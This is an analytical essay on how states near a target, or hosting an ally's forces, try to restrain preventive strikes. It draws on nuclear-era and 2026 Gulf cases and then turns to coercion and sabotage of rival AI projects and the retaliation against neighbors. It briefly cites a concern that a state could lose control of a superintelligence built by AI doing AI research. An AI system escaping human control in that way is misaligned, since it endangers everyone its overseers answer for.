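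A frontline state can withhold its troops from the war that might follow a strike. This matters if the plan includes an invasion, but a standoff strike by aircraft and missiles needs no local soldiers, which is one reason Kim Young-sam's 1994 threat to withhold South Korean troops was weak.

A frontline state with a right to be consulted can keep its ally from striking secretly or hastily. The ally has to explain the strike beforehand or lose the frontline state's trust, but it can hear the objection and attack anyway. Joint command gives the frontline state a say only over the forces under that command, which in Korea did not include bombers on Guam.

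Lobbying can stop a strike only by persuading the striking power's leaders that retaliation is more likely or would be more damaging than they thought, or that they should care more about who suffers it. It doesn't withhold anything they need to carry out the strike. They may also hear the opposite from another ally, or from the same one if the Washington Post was right about the Saudi crown prince.

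A mediator tries to remove the reason for a strike by getting the target state to make concessions. Jimmy Carter managed this in Pyongyang, though he came from the country considering a strike, not from a frontline state. Mediation works only if that country waits for the result, which the United States did not do when Oman was mediating in February 2026.

A frontline state can promise the target state that it will stay out of an attack, but this mostly protects the frontline state itself. If the promise reduces the retaliation against it, a strike can become more likely, because the striking power has less reason to hold back. In the earlier hostage calculation, the striking power held back if it gave its ally's expected losses a weight above 0.15. If a promise of neutrality halved those losses, from 60 to 30, it would hold back only if the weight exceeded 0.3. Saudi Arabia's experience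 in 2026 suggests that such promises rarely work that well.

### Britain and the "joint decision," 1950–52

Britain wanted a say over whether the United States would launch atomic attacks from British soil. It was not trying to stop a preventive strike on a weapons program, but it too feared retaliation. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, finds that the risk of early nuclear devastation was a paramount concern for British governments, which hosted important American air bases.

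Britain once had a formal veto over American use of the atomic bomb, because Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had promised in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Leading members of Congress objected strongly to the veto, and American negotiators got rid of it in January 1948. By then the Cold War was making British airfields more important to American planners. After the Korean War began in 1950, the U.S. Air Force delivered atomic bomb casings to bases in Britain but kept the nuclear capsules in the United States, according to the National Security Archive (2005).

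On November 30, 1950, Harry Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using the atomic bomb in Korea. Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington the following week, and on December 7 Truman promised not to consider using it without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950) recorded in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman replied that if a man's word was no good, it "wasn't made any better by writing it down."

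The promise lasted about a day. Truman's advisers drafted a public statement that mentioned only his desire to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

In September 1951 the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that it would be very bad if Britain learned its bases had been used only after a bomb had dropped. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records Acheson's reply that he saw no difficulty in consulting Britain before using those bases, but that American action from elsewhere was a different matter.

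When officials took up the question again that week, H. Freeman Matthews of the State Department said that Britain's agreement would "obviously be required" before the United States used British bases for military operations, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Nitze)*. But Paul Nitze refused any commitment that limited American freedom to go to war or use the bomb, or even obliged Washington to hold talks first. The British ambassador, Oliver Franks, conceded that the problem of controlling the bases was "essentially illusory," because the real question was much wider. If American bombers started a general war from somewhere else, the Soviet Union would still have had every reason to destroy the airfields in Britain.

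Under an understanding the two governments reached that October, any use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision," made "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time." Churchill, who had just returned as prime minister, gave this wording to Parliament in December, according to Hansard (1951). He and Truman repeated it in January in the U.S. State Department's *Communiqué Issued by President Truman and Prime Minister Churchill* (1952).

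The closing phrase left Washington free to act first if it decided there was no time to talk. Questions from members of Parliament revealed other limits over the following years. When asked about Cyprus, Churchill said the agreement applied to bases in the United Kingdom (Hansard (1952)). Harold Macmillan, prime minister in 1957, said the understanding of October 1951 "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard (1957)). When another member asked that day whether it governed American bombers on 15-minute alert, he said it did not concern the forces' state of readiness. The understanding did, however, cover any emergency use of the bases, not only the use of nuclear weapons.

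Britain got a firmer say in 1958, when it agreed to host American Thor missiles under a two-key system designed to prevent either country from launching them alone. But the system covered only the Thors. The United States never accepted a British veto over its other forces in Britain if it thought it had to retaliate quickly against a sudden attack.

The best evidence that the "joint decision" meant something is the US National Security Council's secret *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), which was written for Truman and not to reassure British voters. The study lists the governments that a president might need to approach before using atomic weapons, and singles out those "whose consent is required" for strikes from their bases.

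Still, the arrangement went untested in those years because Truman never ordered an atomic strike. He had his own reasons to avoid one, and American officials told the British they were just as reluctant to fight a general war. Jones concludes that British views could have a restraining influence because Washington knew it would need allied support in such a war. This influence amounted to a practical veto, and its strength depended on how much Washington needed Britain at the time.

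### Saudi Arabia closes its bases, 1998

In early 1998, the United States had fifty F-15 and F-16 fighters at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia to patrol a no-fly zone over Iraq. When Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, the Clinton administration threatened to bomb Iraq and hoped to use Saudi bases for the raids. The Saudis had turned down a similar request in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

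Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spent six hours with Crown Prince Abdullah that February and left without an answer. The Spokesman-Review quoted a Western diplomat who noted that most of the American strike force was on aircraft carriers anyway. Defense Secretary William Cohen then said that he had not asked to use the bases for combat aircraft and didn't plan to, "because we don't think it's necessary," Bevins and Marshall reported in The Independent. He may have meant it, or he may have avoided asking because he expected a refusal.

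In November, after Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspectors, King Fahd told Cohen in person that he would not let his country be a "springboard" for attacks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Saudi King Refuses to Host Attack on Iraq*. The United States and Britain attacked on December 16 without Saudi bases. According to the U.S. Air Force's *1998*, the initial strikes used nearly 200 land- and carrier-based American aircraft, about a dozen British aircraft, and some 250 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The planners had picked nearly 100 targets.

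The Saudi case is good evidence about how easily a striking power can replace a base, but it is poor evidence about fear of retaliation, because the monarchy seems to have worried mainly about its own subjects. They sympathized with ordinary Iraqis and might have reacted badly if the kingdom had helped to bomb Iraq.

A public Saudi refusal may not mean that the kingdom refused in private. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Saudi foreign minister said that allowing patrols from Prince Sultan Air Base did not mean the kingdom would "allow strikes against Iraq from its territories," according to The Irish Times' *Saudis say no agreement on bases*. A year after the invasion, American and Saudi officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the royal family had permitted attacks from three Saudi air bases and let thousands of soldiers stage operations from the kingdom (The Washington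 Times, 2004). For 1998, however, Cohen's public plan to do without Saudi bases supports the Saudi account.

### Turkey's parliament says no, 2003

The Saudi staging areas mattered in 2003 because Turkey had closed another route. The Pentagon wanted to send the heavily armored 4th Infantry Division through Turkey into northern Iraq while the main force attacked from Kuwait. Experts quoted in DW's *Turkish Leadership Weighs Second Vote on U.S. Troops* thought attacking from two directions could shorten the war and reduce American losses.

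On March 1 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 251 in favor, with 19 abstentions, according to DW's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In* (2003). The motion still failed because it needed a majority of the 534 members present, and 264 is just under half. Some early reports said it had passed.

The vote had several causes. Migdalovitz (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for Congress, lists strains inside the governing party, inexperienced leaders and overwhelming public opposition. The powerful Turkish military had not actively supported the motion beforehand, and the president had suggested that it would be unconstitutional. The list does not include fear of Iraqi retaliation, so Turkey, like Saudi Arabia in 1998, is better evidence of whether the method works than of whether fear of retaliation leads states to use it.

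The refusal had a military effect. About 40 cargo ships carrying the division's equipment waited off the Turkish coast, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the delays had made "a credible ground campaign" in the north impossible at the start of the war. The Irish Times' *Invasion set back by at least a week* reported a similar judgment about timing from defense officials and analysts. That judgment is hard to check because the war's starting date also depended on diplomacy.

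But the war began less than three weeks after the vote. The main ground attack came from Kuwait, and General Tommy Franks had the option of flying a lighter force into the north, according to The Battalion. On March 20 Turkey's parliament opened its airspace to American and British planes. The Christian Science Monitor's *US gets overfly rights, but fears Turk invasion in N. Iraq* reports that it then voted to send Turkish troops into northern Iraq, which Washington had tried to prevent. Parliament had forced the Americans to change their plan but had not stopped the invasion, and Turkey was pursuing its own aims in Iraq.

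### Ways round an objection

Carriers and missile-firing ships can attack from international waters without a host country's permission, and long-range bombers can fly from the United States. Iran's western border is about 6,500 miles from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, while its eastern border is about 2,300 miles from Diego Garcia, the British island base in the Indian Ocean, according to The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*. A bomber based in Missouri has to fly nearly three times as far, so it can make fewer trips, with more wear on the aircraft and crew. The distance hardly mattered in June 2025, when the B-2s attacked for only one night, but it mattered much more in February 2026, when Trump was considering a campaign lasting weeks.

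Britain reportedly refused to let Trump use Diego Garcia or RAF Fairford, an airfield in England, for that campaign. A ministry spokesman wouldn't discuss operations. The United States and Israel attacked anyway, and Britain took no part in the initial offensive. The refusal also seems to have hurt Prime Minister Keir Starmer. The Times of London claimed that it was why Trump withdrew his support for Starmer's plan to hand over the islands that include Diego Garcia and lease back the base.

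If one host refuses, another can take its place. The United States spent $1.4 billion expanding Al Udeid in Qatar when it looked possible that Saudi Arabia would oppose an Iraq war, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). In April 2003, the United States announced that all its aircraft would leave Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia by August. *U.S. aircraft leaving Saudi Arabian base* (Garamone, 2003) reports that the defense secretary described the decision as mutual. American forces had returned to the base by 2026. Hosting more of the aircraft also put Qatar in more danger, and Iran fired at Al Udeid in 2025.

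In 1952 Churchill approved of American plans for air bases in North Africa because they would give the Soviet Union countries other than Britain to target. But each additional base made Britain's consent less necessary. Withholding bases works only if all the neighbors refuse, and each may be tempted by the money and protection that come with hosting.

A striking power that needs nothing from an ally can also act without asking. Britain said in June 2025 that the Americans would need its approval to bomb Iran from Diego Garcia. Washington told London about the raid in advance but never asked to use the base. An attack without warning would leave a frontline state less time to evacuate people, clear its airports and get its interceptors ready. A state that objects and seems likely to leak or obstruct the plan gives the striking power a reason not to warn it.

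### How to win consent

Missile defenses lower C, the loss from retaliation, and in the worked example they turned an opponent of the strike into a supporter. This did not clearly happen in any of the cases here. The Gulf states had bought some of the best air defenses available, and at least three of them still lobbied against an attack on Iran.

Security guarantees can make an ally more or less willing to support a strike. A promise to defend the ally from retaliation reduces C and makes consent easier. A promise to protect it indefinitely from a nuclear-armed neighbor reduces H, the harm from the finished weapon, and so makes the strike less valuable to the ally. A striking power that wants consent would do better to offer the first promise, but it may find the two hard to separate because both depend on the same troops and the same reputation for keeping promises.

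Turkey is the best test of whether compensation can overcome a frontline state's opposition. It stood to lose a $15 billion package of loans and grants during its worst recession since 1945. The Turkish stock market fell 12.5 percent on the first trading day after the motion failed. The Christian Science Monitor puts the aid that Washington then withdrew at $6 billion, perhaps counting only part of the package. The money was not enough to carry the motion, but it may well have persuaded many reluctant members to vote yes, and four more votes from the abstainers would have been enough.

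Washington had more success when it asked for less. Turkey refused to admit ground troops when the aid was on offer, but granted overflight after Washington had withdrawn it. Britain also gave way to a smaller request. On March 1, 2026, the day after the Iran war began, Starmer agreed to let the Americans use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose," according to Reuters (2026). American aircraft could attack missile depots and launchers in Iran to stop it from firing across the region.

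The permission covered only facilities that Iran was using against countries not previously involved in the war. In principle, an American pilot flying from Fairford could not attack a launcher to protect American troops or Israel. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could apply this distinction during a war, since Iran was presumably using some of the same sites against all its enemies. Iran also could not tell which flights were defensive, so the restriction gave Britain a legal argument but little protection from retaliation.

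Britain's limited permission restrained the Americans to some extent. An analyst in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026) expected the number of sorties from Britain to stay modest unless the policy changed. On March 20 the government confirmed that the permission also covered missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK allows US to use bases to strike Iranian sites targeting Hormuz* (2026). After the fighting resumed in July, Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, reportedly kept the limited permission (Shafaq News' *UK allows US to use military bases for Iran operations*). Once a host has let an ally's bombers in, it has to refuse each new request separately while that ally is at war.

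Starmer may have consented for reasons other than the shorter target list. Between his refusal and his consent, Iran had attacked Britain's partners in the Gulf, which gave him a legal case for collective self-defense. The value of r in the decision rule had also fallen, because British restraint could no longer prevent the retaliation.

Secrecy may be the easiest inducement to offer. If the anonymous officials were right about 2003, the Saudi rulers accepted widespread operations from their territory as long as they could deny them. Secrecy suits a government that mainly fears its own public, but it gives much less protection against a target state that can track where the aircraft came from.

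### Research on restraint between allies

Political scientists have studied how allies restrain each other, though mostly in situations unlike this one. Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* (2008) examines American attempts to hold Israel back, among other cases. He argues that a stronger ally can restrain a weaker one only if it is willing to use its power. Whether it does so depends on whether its leaders are united, what other security priorities it has, whether it can offer its ally a substitute for fighting, and whether the ally deceives it.

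A frontline state usually has to restrain a stronger ally, so it has less power to use. Two of Pressman's conditions still apply. One is whether the state can offer a substitute for fighting, as Oman tried to do by mediating. The other is whether the striking power conceals its plans, since concealment leaves the frontline state little chance to resist.

Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, model a crisis with three players: a state that makes a demand, a state that receives it, and the receiving state's ally. If the receiving state values the alliance highly, its ally can push it toward a settlement by threatening to withhold support. In a dispute over a weapons program, the striking power makes the demand, so the model doesn't directly cover a frontline state that wants its patron to back down. The reasoning only partly carries over, because an ally's advice should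 count in proportion to the help it can withhold, and a distant power with its own carriers and bombers may need very little help.

### What happened when states objected

| Objector | Means | Did the attack happen? | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1950–52 | Sought consultation and control over its bases | No atomic strike | Truman's own reluctance |
| South Korea, 1994 | Protested by telephone, by Kim's account | No | Perry's fear of war, then the freeze |
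| Saudi Arabia, 1998 | Refused bases | Yes | Carriers and missiles replaced them |
| Turkey, 2003 | Refused passage to ground troops | Yes, without a heavy northern force at the start | Other routes, mainly through Kuwait |
| South Korea, 2017 | Claimed a right of consent | No | North Korea's arsenal |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, January 2026 | Lobbied; Saudi Arabia also closed its airspace | Not until February 28 | American forces still arriving |
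| Britain, February 2026 | Reportedly refused bases | Yes | Other bases available |
| Oman, February 2026 | Mediated | Yes | A dispute about more than nuclear work |
| Five Gulf states, November 2026 | Appealed to Trump | A smaller strike within nine days | Oil prices, elections, talks through Qatar |

When the United States held back from attacking, its leaders had doubts of their own. Perry thought a strike would probably start a war, and Truman did not want a general war. A frontline state's objection could have strengthened those doubts, but nobody can measure by how much. Refusals changed how Washington fought when it was determined to attack. Turkey had the most to withhold because it controlled the northern land route into Iraq, and its refusal kept an entire division out of the opening attack. Kuwait would have had to refuse as well to stop the invasion.

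The table probably understates what objectors can achieve, because it includes only attacks that somebody seriously considered. Planners who expect a frontline state to refuse may drop an option before it reaches the president, which would leave little trace in the record.

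## Who would be hit back if an AI project were attacked?

An attack on an AI project would endanger a different group of countries than an attack on a reactor, because much of the retaliation could come through trade and computer networks instead of by missile. If the attacker used bombs, distance would matter as much as it did in Korea and the Gulf. If it used other means, a country's danger would depend on what it trades with the target, how well it protects its networks, and which bases, factories and data centers it hosts. Taiwan would probably be the most exposed whether the target was China or the United States.

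Much of this section is conjecture because no government has openly attacked a leading AI project. But China has punished South Korea for hosting an American missile defense system, and drones damaged commercial data centers in the Gulf during the 2026 Iran war.

### Disabling a rival's project

Coercing an AI power means using threats or damage to make a leading AI state, in practice the United States or China, slow or abandon an AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that rival states would coerce each other this way. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that wanted to dominate others through AI would expect them to disable its project first, so it might not try.

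In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about a project in which AI systems do AI research without people. Such a project might quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The state might also lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.

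Rivals would begin with espionage to find out how far the project had got. They could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the last step is broader hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the target a chance to back down.

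### Would sabotage stay limited?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation." They mean that a state would sabotage a rival's project because the project threatened it, without waiting for the rival to attack. But the attacker's allies would want to know how the rival would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. They published the comparison five months before the February 2026 attack on Iran. Iran responded to that attack by firing at six Gulf states that had refused to take part in it.

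Their essay discusses other countries mainly as states with their own reasons to fear the project. They argue that even an AI power's allies would worry that it might lose control of its AI, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building AI data centers far from cities. That would protect civilians in the target state, but not those in a neighboring country that hosts the attacker's bombers.

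RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were less confident that sabotage would keep the peace. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, according to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary. For a frontline state, the worst attack would be one on a project that would have failed anyway, because it would risk retaliation for no benefit.

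In a critique that MIRI published as an individual's opinion, not its own, one author doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. If sabotage corrupted their work, developers could go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A delay won't deter a rival that believes it is racing for world dominance, so the threats would have to extend to its other assets. Such threats of punishment carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

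In war games that the essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but didn't stop it. An ally could face retaliation in every round of sabotage, even if the situation might look stable from Washington or Beijing. If each round carried an independent 5 percent chance of serious retaliation against the ally, the chance of at least one such attack over ten rounds would be about 40 percent.

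Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, a clear order of escalating steps gives both sides time to talk, and a rival that saw the stronger measures coming would give up its bid for dominance. So the dispute is largely about whether the early steps would work. If quiet sabotage persuaded the target to stop, its neighbors would have little to fear, but if it only annoyed and delayed the target, the attacker would have to either give up or do something more dangerous.

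Other RAND papers propose ways to make such attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt. Allies would benefit if this prevented a confrontation, but if it failed, a more resilient American AI industry would do little for an ally whose own power grid and data centers remained easy to damage.

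### Matching the response to the attack

The table gives my best guesses about how an AI power would respond to each measure. It includes blocking chip supplies, because Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do that for months or years.

| Measure against the project | Likely counterblow | Who would take most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Arrests, expulsions, more spying | The state that spied |
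| Covert sabotage | Sabotage or cyberattack in return | The attacker's AI companies, and allies with weaker network security |
| Open cyberattack | Cyberattacks on banks, power and communications; trade penalties | The attacker, and allies that helped or seemed to |
| Blocking chips or chipmaking machines | Mineral embargoes, tariffs, boycotts, loss of AI services | The countries that make the chips and machines |
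| Bombs or missiles on data centers | Missiles on bases, a blockade, attacks on chip plants or data centers | Neighbors and countries that host the attacker's forces |

An AI power doesn't have to respond in kind. It could answer a cyberattack with an embargo if the embargo would hurt its enemy's ally more than itself. It could also combine several responses, so an exposed country might face more at once than any single row shows.

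Covert sabotage creates an extra danger for allies. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But a government that has lost a valuable project and can't prove who sabotaged it may suspect everyone who shares intelligence with its rival. An ally that knew nothing about the operation would find it hard to prove its ignorance.

### China's punishment of South Korea over THAAD

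In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, to protect itself from North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory.

China never formally declared sanctions, but its authorities closed dozens of supermarkets owned by Lotte, the South Korean company that had given up a golf course for the missile site. They mostly cited fire safety. In March 2017 Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. South Korean pop stars and television dramas largely disappeared from China. Hyundai and Kia together sold about a third fewer cars there in 2017, although competition from Chinese carmakers probably caused some of that decline.

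The Hyundai Research Institute, a South Korean economic research group, estimated that the dispute could cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won in 2017, about $7.5 billion or 0.5 percent of the country's annual output. The institute put China's loss at 1.1 trillion won, or 0.01 percent of output, so South Korea's estimated loss was about 50 times as large relative to its economy. The Bank of Korea estimated that the dispute reduced South Korea's growth that year by 0.4 percentage points. These figures depend on guesses about how many tourists and car buyers there would have been without the dispute, but the two institutions got similar answers.

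China imposed no comparable penalties on the United States, which owned and operated THAAD, but punished its ally South Korea for hosting the system, as the strategy of holding a neighbor hostage would suggest. China chose its targets carefully, hitting businesses that relied on Chinese shoppers and tourists, who could easily go elsewhere, while still buying the South Korean memory chips that Chinese electronics factories needed. South Korea's total exports to China rose in 2017.

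THAAD stayed in South Korea despite China's pressure. In October 2017 the two governments agreed to repair relations, and South Korea said it was not considering any more THAAD batteries. The pressure may therefore have prevented an expansion, though South Korea might not have wanted one anyway.

THAAD was a defensive system that had destroyed nothing in China. Beijing would have much stronger reasons to punish an ally that helped the United States disable a Chinese AI project, and might accept larger losses to do so. The 2017 estimates are therefore better read as a lower limit than as a forecast.

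### The attacks on Gulf data centers

The data centers hit in the 2026 war belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones," groups of data centers, so that the service is supposed to keep running if one zone fails. Its UAE region had three zones.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records AWS's notices to its customers. Early on March 2, AWS reported errors in one Bahrain zone and blamed a "localized power issue." About 18 hours later, it announced that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike near one of its facilities in Bahrain had damaged that site. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Two of the three Emirati zones were "significantly impaired." Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the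 outages affected banking and payments.

Amazon blamed drone activity for another disruption to its Bahrain region on March 24 but did not say whether a drone had hit the site, according to BTW Media's *AWS Bahrain Cloud Disrupted After Drone Activity*. In April the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. By the end of that month Amazon expected repairs in both countries to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

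Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS said on September 15 it could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS also admitted the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements were "designed to withstand." Those arrangements guard against the failure of one zone, but an enemy can keep firing until it has disabled several.

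Iran claimed more than the operators confirmed. On March 31, its Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies as legitimate targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate*. They accused the companies of belonging to computing and AI networks that supported attacks on Iran. Two days later, they said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government denied this, and Oracle did not confirm any damage. Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a local partner of AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon would not comment on any particular strike that month.

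On July 21 the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. Euronews (2026) had no response from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. AWS said its Bahrain region had been offline since April, so any equipment destroyed that day would not have been serving customers.

Iran also threatened a site built for AI. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center for OpenAI and its partners, is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site's supposed location, near an air base that hosts American troops. According to a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, the UAE now plans to spread the later parts of the campus across the country and may put some facilities underground (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).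 G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned. Oracle is opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but is wary of publishing their locations (Nagraj, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

These changes also affect MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI data centers are vulnerable partly because their size and heat make them hard to bury. The UAE may find this true of the biggest ones. But if a country scattered its computing across many protected sites, an attacker would have to bomb more places to cause the same delay.

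Iran's attacks on AWS in the Gulf show that a state under attack may treat an American company's data centers as fair targets wherever it can reach them, and that businesses in the host country suffer as a result. But Iran was responding to a war on its own territory, and AWS's customers in the Gulf included ordinary banks, so we can't infer from these attacks how China would respond to sabotage of an AI project.

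### If China were the target

If the United States bombed Chinese data centers, the most obvious way for China to respond in kind would be to bomb American ones. Most of those are on American soil, and China, unlike Iran, has missiles that can reach them. But attacking the American mainland would risk nuclear war. China could instead blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that American AI companies depend on. A blockade could damage American AI without China firing at the United States.

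Taiwan would have few ways to avoid retaliation. It is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese coast, imports nearly all its energy, and does much of its trade with China. Its chip plants give Beijing some reason for restraint, since China claims the island and wants them intact. They offer little protection against a blockade, though, which could stop production without destroying them.

South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. Its companies Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the specialized memory that AI chips need, and both have large plants in China that Beijing could shut down or seize without using military force. China was reluctant to restrict South Korean chips in 2017, which is somewhat reassuring, but it would be less reassuring if Washington had already cut China off from the AI processors that use the most advanced memory.

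Japan hosts more than 50,000 American troops, many of them on Okinawa, close to Taiwan. China might fire at Okinawa even after an attack launched from Guam, much as Iran fired at Al Udeid in 2025. This would be more likely if China expected American forces to use the Japanese bases next. Japan also supplies materials and machines that chipmakers need, and it has lost mineral supplies before. In 2010, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, shipments of Chinese rare earths, which are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

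The Philippines would also be exposed because it lets American forces use bases on Luzon, the large island south of Taiwan. Australia is much farther away, but it hosts American forces and sells China much of its iron ore.

These countries would face very different dangers from a quiet cyberattack on a Chinese project than from a physical strike. China would have little reason to start a war with Japan over corrupted software. It could instead attack Japanese computer networks, or cite safety violations to penalize shops in China owned by companies from whichever ally it suspected of helping.

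### If the United States were the target

China would be the state most likely to coerce the United States, and it might do so through Taiwan. It could slow American AI by cutting off Taiwanese chips, without attacking an American data center. Taiwan would then suffer from the attack itself, even if nobody retaliated. If the United States responded with force, it would probably use its bases in Japan and perhaps South Korea, which would give China a reason to attack them. The countries most exposed to a war would therefore be nearly the same as when China is the target, even though the United States is an ocean away from them.

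America's own neighbors would have less to fear from missiles. Canada's main problem could be power outages, because its grid is connected to the American one. A blackout that began in Ohio in 2003 cut power to much of Ontario, and a cyberattack on the power supply of American data centers could cause an outage that spreads across the border in the same way. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States and Mexico about four-fifths, so a severe disruption of the American economy would hurt both.

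Allies much farther away could lose their AI services. Many European and Asian companies rent American computing and use American AI models, so an attack that disabled enough American data centers would interrupt their work too. Like the power failure, this would be damage from the attack, not American retaliation. An ally would need other computing to fall back on, because staying neutral would not prevent the interruption.

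The United States would be most likely to retaliate against allies if some of them joined in the coercion. The Netherlands could apply real pressure because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Washington could respond with tariffs, threaten to withdraw its military protection, or stop American companies from selling AI services to the Dutch. Losing those services might be worse than the tariffs for a country whose hospitals, banks and government offices depended on them.

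The United States already sets conditions for access to its AI technology. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. The United States can also withdraw that access. China has less of this power because several of its leading developers have published models that anyone can download and keep using.

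The UAE would also be exposed because a rival that wanted to slow American AI without attacking the United States could attack American computing in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would then be the site of the original attack as well as a possible victim of retaliation, despite having had no part in the decisions that made the American project seem threatening.

### Where distance still matters

Drones and short-range missiles reach only nearby countries, and a navy can blockade a neighboring island far more easily than a distant one. Amazon lost data centers in Bahrain and the UAE because Iran could hit them, not because they mattered most to the company. Military bases can make a country far from the target worth a long-range missile, but the cheapest weapons still threaten the countries closest to the target.

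A cyberattack can reach the Netherlands as quickly as Taiwan. The risk depends on whether the attacker can get into the network and how much damage it can do there. A government could reduce this risk without moving any bases, by improving security, keeping backups abroad and making sure hospitals can work without the internet. Taiwan's geography would still leave it vulnerable, because ships could cut the undersea cables that carry most of its data.

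Distance matters somewhat for trade penalties. An embargo works at any distance, but countries usually trade more with their neighbors, so those near China tend to be more exposed to Chinese penalties as well as Chinese missiles. South Korea was an easy target in 2017 partly because many Chinese tourists lived a short flight away. Distance hardly matters for AI services, and a country on the other side of the world from the United States could be among the most exposed to losing access if it had no other supplier.

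## Would states near an AI power oppose coercion or lead it?

Most states near an AI power would probably oppose an attack on its data centers, for the same reasons Seoul and Riyadh opposed air strikes. Economic pressure is a harder case, because some exposed states make the chips and chipmaking machines that AI projects need and could start or block an embargo. A few researchers want such states to lead a worldwide effort to stop superintelligence. None of the South Korean, Japanese or Dutch statements described below goes nearly that far. Those governments mostly wanted more AI, and the Dutch were resisting American demands for tighter controls on China.

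### What the argument from the nuclear cases assumes

The nuclear cases suggest that an AI power's neighbors would oppose an attack on it and might be able to prevent one. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The neighbor would take much of the counterblow.
2. It would fear the counterblow more than it feared the project's success.
3. The striking power would need its consent.
4. Its objection would therefore count.

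An open attack would probably bring retaliation against the neighbors, while a cyberattack would put them in less danger. The method also determines how much the coercing state needs other countries' consent. A cyberattack doesn't require a neighbor's airfield, but a chip embargo works only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines cooperate. The Netherlands makes such machines, so although it is thousands of miles from China, it has more say over an embargo than Japan would have over a cyberattack.

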